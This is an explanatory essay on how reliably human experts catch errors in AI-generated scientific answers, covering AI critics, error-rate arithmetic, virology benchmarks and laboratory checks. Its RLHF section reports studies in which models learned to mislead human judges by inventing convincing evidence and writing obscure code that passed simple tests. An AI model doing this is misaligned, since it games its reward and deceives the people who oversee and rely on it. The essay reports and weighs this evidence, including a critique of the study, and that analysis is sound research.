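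Someone who uses an AI critic has to recognise its wrong criticisms, and this may be hard even for specialists. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 86% of the time. But most criticisms were correct, so much of this agreement could be chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer another correction, which gives 0.82, because they consider it better suited to such lopsided ratings. The low kappa still means that the two scientists often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong.

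About 26% of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. An AI critic can therefore help a specialist find problems that other specialists missed. For example, one AI criticism, based on the code for a method of simulating molecules, was that a key calculation would fail if some of its inputs became too similar. A scientist can test a claim like that by running the code, without trusting the AI.

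Adding AI critics would help less than adding people, because AI reviewers repeat each other more often. When a point from one AI reviewer was compared with a point from another, the two made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human referees.

AI and human reviewers seem to notice different things. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared their reviews of statistical analyses of data that change over time. The AI reviewers were good at catching coding errors and invalid methods that people often overlooked, but they were worse at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the subject. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) found that authors and reviewers at a large AI conference rated AI reviews above human ones for technical accuracy. However, that survey measured opinion, and a confident but mistaken criticism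 may also seem technically accurate.

All these studies evaluate the criticism itself, mostly criticism of papers that people wrote. None measures whether physicists or biologists with an AI critic reject more wrong AI-generated answers, or how many correct ones they also reject. The benefit probably depends on how easily the scientist can check the critic's claims.

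## How much expert review removes as models near the limit of expert knowledge

Three numbers determine residual error: the share of the model's answers that are wrong (e), the reviewer's hit rate (h) and the false alarm rate (f). Wrong answers that the reviewer accepts make up e(1 − h) of the total, and right answers that the reviewer accepts make up (1 − e)(1 − f). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore:

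residual error = e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

### Two invented cases

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 answers from a weaker model and 1,000 from a stronger one. The numbers in the table are imaginary.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers before review | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) |
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 240 | 10 |
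| Right answers rejected | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 40 |
| Right answers accepted | 630 | 855 |
| Residual error | 8.7% | 4.5% |

Review cuts the weaker model's error rate from 30% to 8.7%, but it cuts the stronger model's only from 5% to 4.5%. With the stronger model, the reviewer also rejects more than nine correct answers for every error they catch.

If the hit rate had stayed at 80%, the stronger model's residual error would have been 1.2%, and the reviewer would have rejected about 2.4 right answers per error. Some rejections of right answers are therefore unavoidable when errors are rare, but review achieves so little here mainly because the hit rate is low.

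Review multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − h)/(1 − f), which is 0.22 for the weaker model and 0.89 for the stronger one. It leaves the odds unchanged if h equals f and raises them if h is lower than f. As a reviewer, the chemist whose answers outside his own field were worse than GPT-5.4's might have raised the error rate there from 15% to 23%.

### Why the hit rate may fall with the error rate

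Both columns of the table could describe the same reviewer. Suppose the weaker model makes 300 errors. Specialists usually recognise 250 of these, and the reviewer catches 230 of them. The other 50 are on points where specialists are themselves unsure, and the reviewer catches 10. The overall hit rate is 240 out of 300, or 80%. If the stronger model makes only the last 50 errors, the hit rate drops to 20%, although the reviewer knows as much as before.

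Real models don't lose all their easy errors first. They learn from much of the same literature as specialists, so they probably improve first on well-documented facts that specialists also know. But they can still be wrong about things a specialist knows well, as GPT-5.4 often was within the same chemist's field. If models keep making such errors, the share of errors that specialists catch could stay high even when errors are rare.

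Studies with planted errors can miss this problem, because researchers tend to plant errors that people can verify. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to review an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The reviewers distinguished planted errors from sound scores fairly well (AUC 0.77). However, the researchers had changed each planted score by at least two points on a five-point scale and left out errors that a viewer could recognise only with knowledge from outside the video.

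Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors because errors are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read in that time showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer.

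| | Cancer in about 1% of cases | Cancer in 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 27% |

Each of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in normal work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the session. Evans and colleagues suggest that people who rarely see a target need stronger evidence before they report one. This would explain why false alarms also seemed less common in normal work, although that difference could be due to chance. If these rates applied to a model that was wrong 5% of the time, the residual error would be 1.9% at the radiologists' everyday rates and 0.9% at their session rates.

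The comparison isn't perfect, because the first readings took place in a clinic and the second in an experiment. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which conditions were more alike. People missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment with medical images in which this effect did not appear, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. All these studies involved searching images, and reading a derivation may be different.

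Reviewers may also relax after a model has been right. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the paper calls the evidence suggestive. Participants were often very confident after missing a defect, so they had no reason to look harder the next time.

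### Virology tests on which models outscore experts

Some of the clearest comparisons between models and specialists come from virology. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Each question lists statements, and an answer counts only if it includes all the true ones and no false ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and their colleagues' help.

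*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on a virology test in 2025 and outperformed 94% of the expert virologists. Zhang and colleagues add that it did so even within the experts' own specialities. Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*. The top score on the virology test's text-only questions more than quadrupled over that period.

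Newer models do better still. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) reports that the language model Beam scored 52%, tying for third among 13 models, while experts scored 21.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for experts.

The scoring makes these gaps look larger than the underlying differences in knowledge. On a question with five statements, someone who independently judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get all five right 22% of the time (0.74 to the power of 5). To score 52%, they would need to judge each one correctly about 88% of the time. The experts may therefore have been right about most individual statements.

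Still, a virologist who rejected every answer that differed from their own would reject many right answers. If the model is right on 52% of questions and the virologist on 21%, the virologist would reject at least 31 of every 52 right answers, a false alarm rate of at least about 60%. This assumes the virologist would do as well on the whole test as the experts did on average. The virologist would probably also reject most of the wrong answers, because a question with several statements has many possible wrong answers.

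Zhang and colleagues write that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Their study does not test this claim, because no expert reviewed the models' answers. A virologist who read a model's reasons might recognise a mistake on a question they could not have answered themselves, or might be persuaded by a false reason.

The test shows that the model does better than most experts working alone, but it can't show that the model can answer questions that no expert can, because virologists also wrote the questions and the answer key. The person who wrote a question might still notice a wrong answer to it immediately, but an ordinary reviewer has much narrower expertise than the group that wrote the test. Justen found that scores on some other biology benchmarks had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of their answer keys contain errors.

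Zhang and colleagues tested how well non-experts use models that know more than they do. Ten people without science backgrounds answered most of the written questions. The models helped novices a lot on the virology test, where they scored 28% with several models and 5% with only the internet. But on a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

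Of the novices with access to models, 83% tried to verify what the models told them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more tended to do better. Some of those who deferred less may have rejected right answers or asked the models poor questions. When novices with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. If people like these answered only what they knew and deferred on the rest, they would mostly defer.

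### Training models on human approval

A model's training can also affect how easy its errors are to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. If people can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward. Training could then make wrong answers more convincing without making them rarer, so h would fall while e stayed the same.

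Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small open models. One answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

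Training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. To compare errors fairly, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The hit rates below are calculated from their figures and count an answer as caught if the person did not approve it.

| Task and source of the reward | Hit rate before training | Hit rate after training |
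| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 70% | 52% |

After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed the few simple tests people tried. People spent about as long on these answers as on the earlier ones, so less effort doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

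Later work casts doubt on how far these numbers apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR blog, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that the software had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model that supplied the rewards never received the passages. For programming, the software had cut short about a third of the problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

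Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the reading experiments with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign that the model was learning to exploit the reward. When they shortened the passages again with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still saw no sign of exploitation. The original result therefore seems fragile. However, they did not repeat the tests with people, and they still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

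The mistake in the code makes the experiment a poor guide to normal training, but it also created a situation somewhat like research at the edge of expert knowledge, because the judge could not tell which answer was right and could only reward the one that sounded better. But the model being trained could not work out the answer either, whereas a strong model might.

More recent studies have found the same tension between pleasing people and being accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also led to more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 participants and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more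 persuasive on political issues also made their claims less accurate.

The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were not experts judging science, and some of the models were trained specifically to persuade. We don't yet know how much ordinary model training lowers the share of errors that scientists catch. Wen and colleagues' result with rewards for correctness suggests that the risk is smaller where developers can check answers without relying on human judgment.

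### Better models and easier checks

Readers may be better off with a stronger model even if reviewers catch few of its errors. In the invented example, the stronger model's error rate before review (5%) is lower than the weaker model's after review (8.7%). A low hit rate matters most to someone who needs an error rate well below the model's own.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. A physicist who can't solve an equation can often test a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. Tests like these let reviewers catch errors in answers they couldn't have produced themselves. But many scientific answers, such as a summary of the evidence for a theory, can't be checked this way.

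In mathematics, a program can confirm that every step of a proof follows from the rules, if the proof is written in a formal language. The program isn't influenced by good prose, and it is no more likely to miss an error in an obscure field than in a familiar one. Someone still has to check that the theorem is the intended one, because the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. But checking one statement is usually far easier than checking a long proof.

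Many fields can also test ideas by running code or a simulation. Mihai Codreanu, an economist at Google who studies how scientists use AI, says in an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that computational fields can propose and test an idea entirely on a computer. He adds that large simulations are expensive and need good data. A simulation is also only as reliable as its assumptions, so it can show that a result follows from a model of a molecule without showing that real molecules behave that way.

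### Authors who must explain their proofs

Even fields with strict standards of proof depend on readers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video with each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that authors can now use AI to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the work for 20 to 30 minutes.

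An author who has to explain a proof may notice a gap while preparing the talk. But the talk tests whether the author understands the proof, not whether it is correct, and people can understand and explain a wrong argument. Stephen Hsu knew his quantum mechanics paper well enough to defend it in public, yet other physicists found its main argument faulty. STOC's reviewers still mainly judge the paper, although they may reject it solely because the talk is poor.

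Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and they would have little time to. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. That is about 17 papers for each of the 99 programme committee members, and at least 555 hours of video in total. Reviewers can use language models to help check the papers, but the conference expects them to make their own judgments.

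### Checks that have to wait for the laboratory

In much of chemistry and biology, only an experiment can settle whether an answer is correct, as with the YciO protein. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, who works on automated research at Stanford University, says that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be very expensive.

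AI may therefore supply ideas faster than scientists can test them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

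Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saves seven hours. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking.

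These are the scientists' own estimates, and they don't show how many errors the checking found. Many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, which sells AI products. Hall also notes that the participants came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent AI users.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output. They did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise, which is encouraging if those are the answers most likely to contain subtle errors. The study, by researchers working with OpenAI, can't show what scientists checked outside the chat or whether they accepted a wrong answer after asking about it.

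When laboratory time is scarce, a reviewer's doubts can help decide what to test first. In the hypothetical case of the stronger model, the reviewer rejects 105 answers, 10 of which are wrong. A random sample of 105 answers would contain only about 5 errors, so testing the rejected answers roughly doubles the number of errors found, even with this weak reviewer. The tests would also show that the other 95 rejected answers were right.

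The other 40 errors are among the 895 answers the reviewer accepted, which the laboratory would have no reason to test. Testing a random sample of accepted answers would show roughly how many errors the reviewer was missing. For hospitals, Evans and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of continually adding cases with a known diagnosis to radiologists' normal work. A laboratory could do the same with AI-generated answers it knows to be wrong, although it could only use errors that someone has already found.
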